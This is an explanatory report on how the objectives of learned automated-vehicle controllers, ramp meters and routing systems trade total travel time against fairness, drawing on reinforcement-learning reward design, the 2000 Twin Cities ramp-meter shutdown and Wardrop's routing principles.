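# Choosing objectives for learned controllers of automated vehicles in mixed traffic

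## Mixed traffic, learned controllers and their objectives

In an automated vehicle, software sets the speed or the steering for at least part of a trip. Examples range from a family car with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the car in front, to a taxi with no steering wheel. Traffic is mixed when automated and human-driven vehicles share a road, and the penetration rate is the share of those vehicles that are automated. Roads are likely to stay mixed for a long time. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) cites a forecast of full adoption in selected areas as early as 2050, which is still more than two decades away.

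A learned controller is a driving policy produced by training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Its designers specify the score instead of writing rules by hand for when to brake or how closely to follow. The controller's objective is the quantity that training maximises or minimises, together with any constraints on it. On a shared road, that objective also affects people who had no say in it, such as the driver behind who has to brake or the cyclist waiting for a gap.

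### From a reward function to a driving policy

A controller is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. In Wu and colleagues' simulated ring-road experiment, the controller takes the automated car's speed, its speed relative to the car ahead, and the gap between them, and returns an acceleration. The network can be tiny; one version had two hidden layers of three units each. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, add a fourth input, a safe time gap in seconds, so that the same trained network can follow closely or hang back. Their controller's output ranges from braking at 4 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s². Other controllers also choose a lane, and some choose a route, but the training works on the same principle.

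Time advances in short steps. At step $t$ the road is in some state $s_t$, the controller takes an action $a_t$, the road moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and a formula called the reward function, $R$, gives that step a score. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that assigns actions (or probabilities of actions) to states. The return of a whole drive is the sum of its step rewards:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

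Here $\tau$ is the record of states and actions from the first step to the last, step $N$. Traffic is partly random, so one policy produces many different drives, and the training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[G(\tau)]$. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) use this notation to point out that $J$ ranks all possible policies and that changing $R$ usually changes the ranking. A better algorithm finds the top-ranked policy more reliably but does not fix a bad ranking.

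Many algorithms also discount, multiplying a reward $i$ steps away by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is at most 1. Discounting can matter a good deal. For example, with steps of a tenth of a second and $\gamma=0.99$, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a jam that forms a minute from now counts for about 0.2%.

Wu and colleagues use policy-gradient methods. The policy drives with some randomness, and the algorithm compares the returns and adjusts the network's parameters to make the actions that preceded high returns more probable. Kumar and colleagues use an algorithm that also learns to predict future reward and shifts the policy towards actions for which it predicts high reward. Their simulated car spent 2,000 episodes following lead vehicles whose movements came from recordings made in April 2005 on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. The scores stayed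 low for about 600 episodes, rose quickly from around the 700th, and then levelled off.

Their reward function is a fair specimen of the kind. While the car has not hit anything, each step earns

$$R=w_1 f_{\text{collision time}}+w_2 f_{\text{efficiency}}+w_3 f_{\text{jerk}}+w_4 f_{\text{speed}}+w_5 f_{\text{fuel}}$$

and a collision incurs a fixed penalty of −50, with a weight of its own. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, and its term falls from 0 to −1 as that time drops from a threshold towards zero. The efficiency term peaks when the gap equals a standstill distance plus speed times the safe time gap. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stands in for discomfort. The speed term subtracts only above the limit, and the fuel term pays for distance covered per unit of fuel. Kumar and colleagues included the efficiency term because a car that avoids short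 collision times and does nothing else will leave long gaps and waste road capacity. They took the formula and its weights from their own earlier controller for signalled intersections and removed the parts about signals.

The weights determine how much discomfort a slightly better gap is worth. All five terms concern the automated car or the car in front of it, and none accounts for the driver behind, who has to respond to every acceleration the formula encourages. Omissions like this are one reason a policy can raise its score while making the intended outcome worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Instead of writing a formula, some designers infer an objective from recordings of human driving.

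### Measuring traffic

To put "good traffic" into a reward function, a designer needs a measure of it, and traffic engineering offers several. The basic three are flow (vehicles per hour), density (vehicles per kilometre) and mean speed. Kumar and colleagues compute them with definitions that the traffic researcher Leslie Edie published in 1963. Take a stretch of road and a period of time, and call the length multiplied by the duration $|A|$. Let vehicle $i$ travel a distance $x_i$ and spend a time $t_i$ inside that region. Then

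$$\text{density } k=\frac{\sum t_i}{|A|},\qquad \text{flow } q=\frac{\sum x_i}{|A|},\qquad \text{mean speed } v=\frac{q}{k}=\frac{\sum x_i}{\sum t_i}$$

Total travel time is the sum of the times that all vehicles spend on their trips, or on the measured part of those trips. Delay is travel time beyond what the same trip would take on an empty road. Throughput is the number of vehicles that pass a point or leave a network per hour, so at a single point it is the same as flow.

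Flow equals density times speed, and speed drops as a road fills. Flow therefore rises with density up to a maximum, the road's capacity, and then falls. Traffic is slow when a road is at capacity. In Kumar and colleagues' simulation of human traffic, flow peaked at 1,596 vehicles an hour, at a density of 45 vehicles per kilometre. This implies a mean speed of about 35 km/h, compared with the lead vehicle's free-flow speed of 90 km/h.

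A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. In one hour, 1,800 drivers want to use a one-kilometre stretch of motorway with an empty-road speed of 90 km/h. In state A, a signal on the entry ramp limits access, and 1,600 drivers get through at 80 km/h. The other 200 join a queue that grows steadily over the hour and averages 100 vehicles. In state B, access is not limited, and all 1,800 get through at 45 km/h.

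| Measure, over one hour | State A | State B | Better state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed on the kilometre | 80 km/h | 45 km/h | A |
| Throughput | 1,600 vehicles | 1,800 vehicles | B |
| Total travel time on the kilometre | 20 vehicle-hours | 40 vehicle-hours | A |
| Total delay on the kilometre | 2.2 vehicle-hours | 20 vehicle-hours | A |
| Total travel time including the ramp | 120 vehicle-hours | 40 vehicle-hours | B |

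Mean speed and throughput disagree, as one might expect. The more awkward disagreement is between the third row and the last, because both report total travel time. They differ only in where the measuring stops. A controller trained on the third row would learn to prefer state A, and the hundred vehicle-hours on the ramp would cost it nothing. (The numbers could of course go the other way. If state B were dense enough for flow to collapse, holding some drivers back could save time for nearly everyone.)

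### The simulated human driver

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of drives, many of them bad, so nearly all of this training happens in simulators. A simulator of mixed traffic needs simulated people, and the usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that turns a driver's situation into an acceleration. In words: the driver speeds up towards a preferred speed, more gently as that speed comes closer, and eases off or brakes as the gap ahead shrinks below a desired gap. The desired gap grows with speed and grows sharply when the driver is closing in on the car in front. Wu and colleagues write it as

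$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad H=s_0+\max\left(0,\;vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

where $v$ is the driver's speed, $h$ the actual gap, $H$ the desired gap and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. Their settings are a preferred speed $v_0$ of 30 m/s, a time gap $T$ of 1 second, a standstill gap $s_0$ of 2 metres, and values of 1 and 1.5 m/s² for $a$ and $b$, which govern acceleration and braking. With those numbers a driver who follows at a steady 20 m/s settles about 25 metres behind the car ahead. If that car slows by just 1 m/s, the model driver begins to brake at about 0.7 m/s².

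Chains of such drivers produce stop-and-go waves, bands of slow traffic that travel backwards along a road as drivers brake and accelerate. The physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues had observed these waves with real drivers when 22 cars circled a 230-metre track with no junctions or obstacles. Wu and colleagues rebuilt that track in simulation with 21 model drivers and one learned controller. In theory, all 22 cars could circulate at one constant speed and spacing, but with human-like drivers, small disturbances grow until a wave forms. Wu and colleagues treat the constant speed as an approximate upper limit on what a controller can achieve, and the average speed with waves as the lower limit. They calculate both from the Intelligent Driver Model.

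The simulated jam, the method for reducing it and the measure of that method's success all depend on one equation. Traffic researchers use this equation widely because it reproduces traffic waves. However, the simulated driver responds only to the car ahead, reacts without delay in this version, never changes lane, and follows the same formula however the automated car behaves. Real drivers may behave differently, and training only on this model does not expose a controller to those differences.

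When Kumar and colleagues replaced every simulated human driver with a learned vehicle, capacity rose by 7.5%, from 1,596 to 1,716 vehicles an hour. With 25% learned vehicles, the gain was 0.8%. In other runs, with learned vehicles only, they varied the time gap. Capacity was 1,773 vehicles an hour when 60% of the vehicles kept a one-second gap and 1,508 when 60% kept a two-second gap. That drop of about 15% is twice the size of the gain from full automation. The Intelligent Driver Model also has a time-gap parameter, so modestly changing how closely people are assumed to follow could plausibly erase the 7.5% gain or double it.

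Recorded traffic only partly solves this problem. Kumar and colleagues compared fuel use against the model rather than the recorded drivers because cameras capture position, and the accelerations derived from it are too noisy to estimate fuel use. A recorded car also repeats what it did in 2005, regardless of what the learned car behind it does.

### Whose journey the objective counts

A designer can define the objective for one vehicle's trip, a fleet, or the whole road, and this choice determines whose time and risk the objective includes.

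For a single trip, the reward covers one car's progress, comfort, fuel use and safety, as in the formula above. Passengers benefit directly. The reward accounts for other drivers, pedestrians and cyclists through collision avoidance and perhaps traffic law, but it doesn't count the time they lose because of the car. It also leaves out residents along the road, who live with the noise and exhaust.

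A fleet objective adds up results across one operator's vehicles. It can justify making one passenger wait so that two others travel sooner, or sending an empty car across town to meet expected demand. Such choices affect passengers and would-be passengers unequally. Empty trips also add traffic around other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, including on residential streets, even when they improve the operator's service. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, examines data filed with California's regulator by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of them without a rider. Miles rose 18% from the previous quarter while rides fell 3%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing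 for new territory or recovering from a pause in freeway service, but could not tell which from the filing.

A whole-road objective counts every vehicle, whoever owns it. The reward on the simulated ring was the average speed of all 22 vehicles, less a penalty for the automated car's own accelerations. Wu and colleagues contrast this with adaptive cruise control, which engineers design around the individual car's pace and comfort. With a whole-road objective, the automated car may hold back to absorb a wave, which delays its passengers a little to help the drivers behind. But average vehicle speed gives a full bus the same weight as a car with one occupant, and it leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and residents whose street has become a faster through route, unless the designer adds a term for them. Knox and colleagues say a driving objective should take all of these groups into account, along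 with regulators and the wider public, and they expect the right weights to differ from region to region.

Commercial robotaxi operators run fleets but sell individual trips, so they probably train and tune their driverless cars mainly for those trips. In late 2026 Waymo runs 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Zoox serves the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas, and Tesla's Cybercab operates in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). In August Baidu (2026) said its Apollo Go service reached 28 cities worldwide, including Dubai, where it offers driverless rides to the public. Partial automation is far more common. A ministry official quoted in Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*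 said that 70.5% of new passenger vehicles in China by July had driver assistance, in which software steers and brakes under a human's supervision. Vehicles that researchers train to improve the traffic around them are a separate and much smaller group, and most exist only in simulation. The engineer Raphael Stern and colleagues tested a physical forerunner among 21 human drivers on a circular track. Wu and colleagues report that it cut fuel consumption by 40%, but it ran on hand-written rules. The two groups also use different roads at present. Much of the research on smoothing traffic concerns freeways, but California barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways on 11 November after they had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets as well, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction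 zone incidents*.

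## What ramp meters and traffic signals taught about optimising totals

Traffic engineers optimised whole-road totals for decades before anyone trained a car to do so. They add up everyone's travel time, delay or fuel use and choose the settings that minimise the sum. Ma and Zhang (2008), in *An Efficiency-Equity Solution to the Integrated Corridor Control Problem*, trace this approach to F. V. Webster's 1958 work on traffic signals and say that nearly all control systems since then have followed it.

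### The signal cycle with the least delay

Webster worked at Britain's Road Research Laboratory, and his problem was how long a signal should take to run once through all its greens. A very short cycle wastes time, because every change loses a few seconds in which hardly anyone moves. A very long one keeps drivers at a red light while the other road stands empty. Webster estimated the delay to all vehicles for many combinations of flow and cycle length, and found that the total is lowest near

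$$C_0=\frac{1.5L+5}{1-Y}$$

Here $L$ is the time lost in each cycle, in seconds, and $Y$ is the sum of one ratio per phase (the period in which one set of movements has green). The ratio is the flow on the phase's busiest approach divided by the flow that approach could discharge under a permanent green.

For example, suppose a main road carries 900 vehicles an hour in each direction and crosses a side street that carries 180 in each direction. Every approach has one lane that could discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour, and the signal loses 10 seconds per cycle. Then $Y$ is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and $C_0$ is 20/0.4, or 50 seconds. Webster's method divides the remaining 40 seconds in proportion to the two ratios, so the main road gets about 33 seconds of green and the side street about 7.

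His estimate of the average delay per vehicle, in its simplified form, gives the effect on each driver:

$$d=0.9\left[\frac{c(1-\lambda)^2}{2(1-\lambda x)}+\frac{x^2}{2q(1-x)}\right]$$

where $c$ is the cycle length, $\lambda$ the share of the cycle that is green, $q$ the number of vehicles that arrive per second, and $x$ the ratio of arrivals to the number the green can serve. The first part is the wait under perfectly even arrivals. The second is the extra wait that arises because cars arrive at random. With the numbers above, a main-road driver loses 9 seconds on average and a side-street driver 39. Those 39 seconds count in full, but only 360 drivers an hour lose them, against 1,800 drivers on the main road.

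The sum leaves out pedestrians. People cross the main road while the side street has green. If the main road is 14 metres from kerb to kerb, including turning and parking lanes, they need about 12 seconds at a normal walking pace, but the optimal signal gives them only 7. As with average speed, a bus counts as one vehicle, even though fifty passengers on a bus that waits 39 seconds on the side street lose more than half an hour in total.

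A small increase in total delay can be enough to correct omissions like these. With a 60-second cycle and 12 seconds of green for the side street, pedestrians can get across, side-street drivers wait 24 seconds instead of 39, and main-road drivers wait 13 instead of 9. Total vehicle delay rises by about 3%. The total changes little near its minimum, so settings that affect individual people very differently can have almost the same total.

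Side-street drivers wait longer as the main road fills. If the main-road flow rises to 1,440 an hour in each direction, $Y$ reaches 0.9 and the formula gives a cycle of 200 seconds. A side-street driver who just missed the green would then wait about three minutes. Engineers don't follow the formula that far. Ma and Zhang note that real controllers usually have minimum and maximum cycle lengths and green times, which are limits added to the delay calculation.

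### How a ramp meter works

A ramp meter is a traffic signal on a freeway entrance ramp that usually lets cars through one at a time. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes a typical layout with sensors in each freeway lane, at the stop line, along the ramp and on the street that feeds it. The sensors all send data to a controller cabinet beside the road.

Ramp meters are meant to break up groups of cars that would otherwise try to merge together and force freeway drivers to brake, and to keep the freeway below the density at which flow breaks down. Suppose 4,200 drivers an hour want to pass a bottleneck that can handle 4,000 an hour while traffic moves freely but only 3,700 once it has jammed. Without meters, the flow breaks down, and after an hour 500 cars are queuing on the freeway. If meters hold back the surplus 200, traffic keeps moving freely and only those 200 are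 still waiting. But they are all on the ramps, and they may not be the drivers who would have waited in the freeway jam.

Many meters adjust themselves by feedback. In ALINEA, a well-known rule, a sensor just past the ramp measures occupancy, the percentage of time that a vehicle is above it, which serves as a stand-in for density. The controller then updates the release rate $r$, in vehicles per hour:

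$$r_k=r_{k-1}+K(\hat o-o_k)$$

With a target occupancy $\hat o$ of 20%, a reading $o_k$ of 23% and a typical gain $K$ of 70, the meter lets in 210 fewer vehicles an hour than before. The formula does not include the length of the ramp queue, which engineers add separately or not at all.

### The Twin Cities shutdown

The Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) first tested ramp meters in 1969. By 2000 it had about 430 of them on roughly 210 miles of freeway around Minneapolis and St Paul. Waits at some ramps had by then grown to 20 minutes or more, according to *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (Streets.mn, 2014) by David Levinson, who studied the system at the University of Minnesota.

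Levinson reports that the engineers in charge did not consider ramp delay an important measure. They reasoned that if the freeway carried more cars at higher speeds, fewer people were using slower routes, so total delay must be falling. In a November 1999 newspaper article, their chief said that drivers with no faster alternative should be encouraged to "change jobs or change houses". Dick Day, a state senator, was then campaigning to switch off every meter. MnDOT commissioned three university studies, none involving a shutdown. Its engineers warned that a shutdown would be catastrophic, but the legislature insisted on one in May 2000.

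Published accounts give the length of the shutdown as six weeks or eight, mainly because it ran longer than planned. The legislature wanted at least four weeks, according to Streets.mn, and a project summary, *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*, says that the meters "were to be shut down for six weeks". They stayed off for nearly eight, from 16 October to 8 December 2000. Levinson explains that bad weather prolonged the test, and that it then continued because no catastrophe had occurred and MnDOT had no new strategy to replace the old one. The measurements took six weeks, including one for drivers to adjust, which may have helped the shorter figure persist.

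Cambridge Systematics, a consulting firm, ran the evaluation without the university researchers or many of MnDOT's ramp meter engineers. Its report, *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001), describes a before-and-after design. The team collected data for five weeks with the meters running normally, from 11 September to 15 October. It then switched every meter in the region to flashing yellow, skipped a week, and collected data for five more. Traffic cameras, incident response and message signs operated as usual. Most measurements came from sections of four freeways and the main streets parallel to them. The team also held focus groups and surveyed 1,500 travellers by telephone, half before the shutdown and half during it.

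| Rush-hour measure, average of the corridors studied | With meters | Without meters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway speed | 53.5 mph | 46.1 mph | −14% |
| Freeway travel time, about 9 miles | 10.8 min | 13.2 min | +22% |
| Standard deviation of that travel time | 2.1 min | 4.0 min | +91% |
| Freeway volume per rush hour period | 14,442 vehicles | 13,168 vehicles | −9% |
| Time on the ramp | 2.6 min | 0.3 min | −2.3 min |

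(MnDOT's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*, a web page with the same title as the project summary, gives the fall in speed as 7%. The measured fall was about 7 miles an hour.)

Crashes are harder to compare because the two periods fell in different seasons. The team counted 261 rush-hour crashes on metered freeways and ramps before the shutdown and 476 during it, a rise of 82%. Much of that rise would have happened anyway as the days shortened and the weather worsened. Cambridge Systematics used earlier years to forecast 377 crashes for the second period, and the actual count was 26% higher. Sideswipes tripled, which fits the idea that merging had become harder. A rough calculation, which treats crashes as independent events and the seasonal forecast as exact, puts the true increase between 9% and 47%, so we can be fairly confident that crashes rose but much less sure by how much.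 The team also reviewed eight earlier studies from other places, which found that meters cut crashes by 32% on average.

The travel-time results have a similar weakness. Speeds differed significantly between wet and dry days, and between days with and without major incidents, but the team pooled all valid observations because most such comparisons showed no significant difference. A wetter second period could explain some of the slowdown, but probably not all of it, since all eight combinations of road and rush hour became slower when the meters were turned off.

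It is also unclear what happened to the missing 9% of traffic. Cambridge Systematics found that some drivers left earlier and that volume on the parallel streets it monitored hardly changed on average. The rest may have used streets outside the study, travelled at other times or stayed at home. The loss of volume matters because travel time per vehicle leaves out people who gave up a trip.

For a driver who waited at a meter and then covered the whole nine miles, the meters added 2.3 minutes on the ramp and saved just under 2.5 on the freeway, a net saving of roughly ten seconds. Across the region, the meters brought an estimated total benefit of $40.0 million a year and cost about $2.6 million a year. Shorter average travel time, the goal the engineers talked about most, contributed only $247,000 of the benefit, or 25,121 hours. Greater reliability contributed $25.4 million, crashes avoided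 $18.2 million and lower emissions $4.1 million, while extra fuel use subtracted $8.0 million because cars burned more at higher speeds. The fuel estimate ignored the benefit of smoother driving, and four other areas reported fuel savings from their meters.

The official figures value the gain in reliability at about a hundred times the gain in average speed. *Travel Time Variability After A Shock* (Zhang and Levinson, 2001) analysed afternoon traffic from the same shutdown and put the reliability benefit at only 37% of the benefit from shorter average times. The published version, *Travel Time Variability after a Shock* (Levinson and Zhang, 2003), valued reliability at $33.1 million a year, reasonably close to the official sum. The official team and Levinson and Zhang agree that meters made freeway journeys more predictable, but they differ widely on how much time the meters saved on average.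 An objective that weighed reliability against average travel time would be subject to the same uncertainty.

### Long trips and short trips

The wait at a meter does not depend on how far a driver travels, but the time saved on the freeway grows with distance. On the averages above, a driver had to travel between eight and nine miles to make up for the wait, though this distance varied a good deal by road. On Route 169, Levinson and Zhang (2004), in *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters*, found that trips of more than three exits gained from metering, while shorter trips lost. They concluded that metering helps the freeway itself but may not improve trip times once ramp delay is included.

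The official field data support the same conclusion when the freeway and ramp times for each road are combined. The table below combines them for a driver who waits at a meter and then drives the full segment.

| Freeway and rush hour | Freeway minutes saved with meters | Ramp minutes added | Net effect of meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-494 southbound, morning | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 min saved |
| I-94 westbound, morning | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 min saved |
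| I-35E southbound, morning | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 min saved |
| I-94 eastbound, afternoon | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 min saved |
| I-94 westbound, afternoon | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 min saved |
| I-35E northbound, afternoon | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 min lost |
| I-35W northbound, morning | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 min lost |
| I-494 northbound, afternoon | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 min lost |

In three of the eight cases, even drivers who stayed on for the whole segment were worse off with meters, and those who left sooner were even worse off. Travellers noticed a difference during the shutdown: those on the I-35W corridor tended to believe their trips had become shorter, while those on I-494 tended to believe theirs had become longer.

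Many people also got the faster freeway without waiting at a meter. Only 54% of rush-hour travellers in the test corridors regularly met a working meter. The other 46% passed meters set to flashing yellow, used bypass lanes for buses and carpools, or joined the freeway beyond the metered area. Travellers with the longest trips, who started furthest from the centre, were the most likely to say that traffic had worsened during the shutdown and the least likely to support keeping the meters off. Senator Day, who wanted to abolish the system, came from Owatonna, a rural community outside the metered area, so his constituents who drove into the cities probably benefited from it.

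A better algorithm for optimising the same total could have made this worse. *Measuring the Equity and Efficiency of Ramp Meters* (Levinson, Zhang and Sheikh, 2004) modelled metering as a linear programme, a problem in which the total is a plain weighted sum, and found that the most efficient control was also the least equitable. A made-up case with two ramps suggests why. Suppose a bottleneck can take 90 fewer cars than are heading for it. It lies on the route of 90% of the drivers who enter at ramp A and 45% of those who enter at ramp B. Holding 100 cars at A would therefore keep 90 out of the bottleneck, as would holding 200 at B. The lowest total puts the entire wait on A, day after day, because sharing the wait between two groups does nothing to lower a plain sum of minutes.

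Zhang and Levinson (2005), in *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, propose a controller that minimises weighted travel time instead of the plain total. Under certain assumptions, this amounts to penalising ramp delay non-linearly. Suppose the penalty is the square of the wait in minutes. Ten drivers who wait two minutes each then score 40, and one driver who waits twenty minutes scores 400, although the total wait is 20 minutes in both cases. Zhang and Levinson tested a family of strategies that give equity more or less weight in a traffic simulator. *C-EQ-ALINEA* (2026), a more recent proposal for equitable metering, says that a related weighted-time method spreads delay more fairly but that its weights need careful calibration. That objection seems right, because somebody has to decide how many two-minute waits are as bad as one twenty-minute wait, and no traffic measurement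 can settle it.

Researchers still disagree about how much a fairer policy reduces efficiency. Ma and Zhang note that some researchers think efficiency and equity conflict, while a simulation study found one control algorithm that was fairer than another at a similar level of efficiency. In their own simulations of a corridor with both signals and meters, the efficiency score was largely independent of the equity scores. This need not contradict Levinson and colleagues, because the policy that exactly minimises a total can be very unequal while one with a slightly higher total treats people much more evenly, as with the side street and the 60-second cycle. Both findings come from models, and fairness could reduce efficiency more on a real corridor.

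Some cities used simple rules to address how ramp metering distributed delay. Cambridge Systematics reports that equity concerns led Detroit's operators to meter ramps near the city centre only in the off-peak direction. Without such a rule, residents near the centre might wait at a red light in the morning so that suburban commuters who had joined further out could keep moving past them. Seattle ran one of its meters only in the afternoon rush hour, as a compromise with neighbourhood groups. Minimising total travel time would not produce either rule, because each requires someone to decide which group should not have to wait for another.

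### What changed after the test

Cambridge Systematics concluded that the meters were a good investment but that MnDOT should change how it ran them. The public largely agreed. Among corridor travellers, support for keeping the meters in a modified form rose from about 60% before the test to 70% during it, while support for going back to the old settings fell from about 20% to 10%. Support for a permanent shutdown stayed at about 20%. People most often asked for shorter waits, shorter operating hours, fewer meters and more green time when the freeway was quiet.

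When MnDOT turned the meters back on in December 2000, it left some of them off, cut operation to four hours a day and released cars faster. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that a follow-up a year later found freeway speeds 5 to 10% lower and travel times 5 to 10% longer than under full metering in 2000. Safety had not returned to its earlier level. Traffic growth over the year may explain some of the decline, since the comparison had no control group. Yet support for switching the meters off fell from 21% to about 14%, which the department's summary attributes to the limits on waiting time. Commuters apparently preferred a somewhat slower freeway with tolerable ramp waits to the faster one that had scored better.

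MnDOT began introducing a permanent replacement in 2002. It caps waits at four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between freeways, and is meant to keep queues from backing up onto nearby streets. MnDOT's undated page *Ramp meters*, which gives a count of 433 ramp meters in the region, still lists these limits as goals. LRRB's *Improving Minneapolis/St. Paul's Ramp Metering System for Smoother Traffic Flow* (2009), a summary of research for MnDOT, describes the four-minute cap as department policy in the text but as Minnesota law in a caption, so its legal status is unclear.

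Every 30 seconds the system adjusts the meters to conditions on the freeway and on the ramp. When a ramp queue grows too long, the cap makes the meter speed up even if the freeway is jammed, which looks wrong to drivers. A controller that optimised only freeway flow would slow the meter down. MnDOT leaves some very busy ramps unmetered because it could not meter them effectively within the limit.

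Michalopoulos, Xin and Hourdos (2005), in *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation*, compared the new strategy with the old one, which MnDOT had designed to favour freeway flow, and found much shorter ramp delays and queues under the new one. But *Improving Minnesota's Stratified Ramp Control Strategy* reports that an early evaluation found the strict limit on waits had compromised freeway performance.

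Poor measurement caused part of that loss. The controller has to estimate how many cars are on a ramp to predict how long they will wait, and a wrong count either lets the wait exceed the cap or releases cars onto the freeway too early. Researchers at the University of Minnesota improved the queue estimates and the rule for the minimum release rate. In simulation, with the four-minute cap still in place, these changes cut total travel time by nearly 5% and also reduced ramp delays.

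## Routing, induced traffic and the average journey

A routing system controls which way drivers go, whereas a signal or a ramp meter controls when they can go. Routing can shorten the average journey by sending some people along slower roads.

### Wardrop's two principles

Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952) described two ways in which traffic could divide among alternative routes. In the first, now called the user equilibrium, every route in use takes the same time and no unused route would be quicker. Wardrop thought this quite likely in practice, because traffic tends to settle once no driver can save time by switching routes. In the second, now called the system optimum, the average journey time is as short as possible. He called this the most efficient because it uses the fewest vehicle-hours, though the saving over the equilibrium was small in his made-up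 example with three routes.

A simpler example has two roads between a suburb and a city. A detour always takes 1.2 hours. A bridge takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use it, so it takes an hour if everyone does. At the user equilibrium everyone takes the bridge, since even then it is 12 minutes quicker than the detour. The average journey, in hours, is

$$T(x)=x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1.2$$

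which is lowest at $x=0.6$. The bridge then takes 0.6 hours, and the other 40% of drivers spend 1.2 hours on the detour. The average falls from 1 hour to 0.84. Six drivers in ten save 24 minutes, and four in ten lose 12 minutes, or 20%.

Drivers who each minimise their own time don't reach this optimum because they ignore the delay they cause to others. When everyone is on the bridge, a driver who moves to the detour loses 12 minutes but saves the others a combined hour. A driver on the bridge spends $x$ hours there and adds a combined $x$ hours to other people's journeys. The total, $2x$, is the marginal cost of using the bridge, and it equals the detour's 1.2 hours when $x$ is 0.6. A toll worth 0.6 hours of a driver's time would hold traffic at the optimum. But every driver would then lose the equivalent of 1.2 hours, either in time on the detour or in time and toll on the bridge. That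 is worse than the hour they each spent without the toll, unless the revenue is returned to them.

### How unfair the optimum can be

The saving and the sacrifice both depend on the length of the detour, as this table shows for the same bridge.

| Time on the detour | Share sent there at the optimum | Fall in average time | Extra time for those sent there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 hour | 50% | 25% | none |
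| 1.2 hours | 40% | 16% | 20% |
| 1.5 hours | 25% | 6% | 50% |
| 1.8 hours | 10% | 1% | 80% |

In the last row, one driver in ten loses 48 minutes so that the average journey is about 36 seconds shorter. An algorithm that minimises total travel time would produce this result every day. Roughgarden's *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* takes the same example to its limit, where a tiny group of drivers, whom he calls "martyrs", travel for almost twice as long as they would at equilibrium.

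Roughgarden proved that, under mild conditions, nobody in an optimal plan travels for more than $\gamma$ times the equilibrium journey time, where $\gamma$ is the largest possible ratio of a road's marginal cost to its travel time. All routes in use at the optimum have the same marginal cost, since otherwise moving a driver would lower the total travel time. Suppose that one journey took more than $\gamma$ times the equilibrium time. The shared marginal cost would be at least as large as that journey's time, and every other journey would take at least $1/\gamma$ of the marginal cost. Everyone would then travel for longer than at equilibrium, so the plan could not be optimal.

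If delay grows linearly with traffic, $\gamma$ is at most 2. If it grows with the fourth power, as in a common version of the US Bureau of Public Roads formula, $\gamma$ is at most 5. In that formula, a road that takes $a$ minutes when empty takes $a\,(1+0.15u^4)$ minutes when the traffic is $u$ times its nominal capacity. The ratio approaches 5 only on extremely overloaded roads. At capacity it is 1.75/1.15, or about 1.52, so by the same proof, anyone's extra time is at most about 52% if the optimal plan overloads no road.

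A planner can also minimise total travel time while limiting how much longer any assigned route may be than the alternatives. Jahn, Möhring and Schulz tested this on real-world road networks in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, and their routes performed better than the user equilibrium and were fairer than the pure optimum. Schulz (2006), in *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints*, showed theoretically that the method is efficient and fair when the limit refers to travel times at equilibrium. The limit works best where there are many routes, because the planner can drop the few worst ones and keep most of the time saving. In the bridge and detour example, a 10% limit on extra time would rule out the detour and return the average to 1 hour.

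The result also depends on how the planner measures unfairness. Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, compare three measures, which give different values for the 1.2-hour detour:

- The slowest journey divided by the fastest is 2.
- The slowest journey divided by the equilibrium journey is 1.2.
- The average journey divided by the fastest, which is their own proposal, is 1.4.

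They prove that the worst possible value is the same for all three measures, and that a limit on the average measure permits a lower total than the same limit on slowest over fastest. For instance, a limit of 1.4 on the average measure permits the full optimum. The same limit on slowest over fastest would allow only 14% of drivers on the detour, and the average journey would take 0.91 hours.

Su and colleagues argue that a worst-case measure is brittle because one outlier can dominate it. This is a fair point, but their own measure can understate a large sacrifice by a minority of drivers. For the 1.8-hour detour it gives 1.1, close to perfectly fair, although one driver in ten takes twice as long as the rest. It gives a less fair score, 1.4, for the 1.2-hour detour, where the sacrifice is far smaller.

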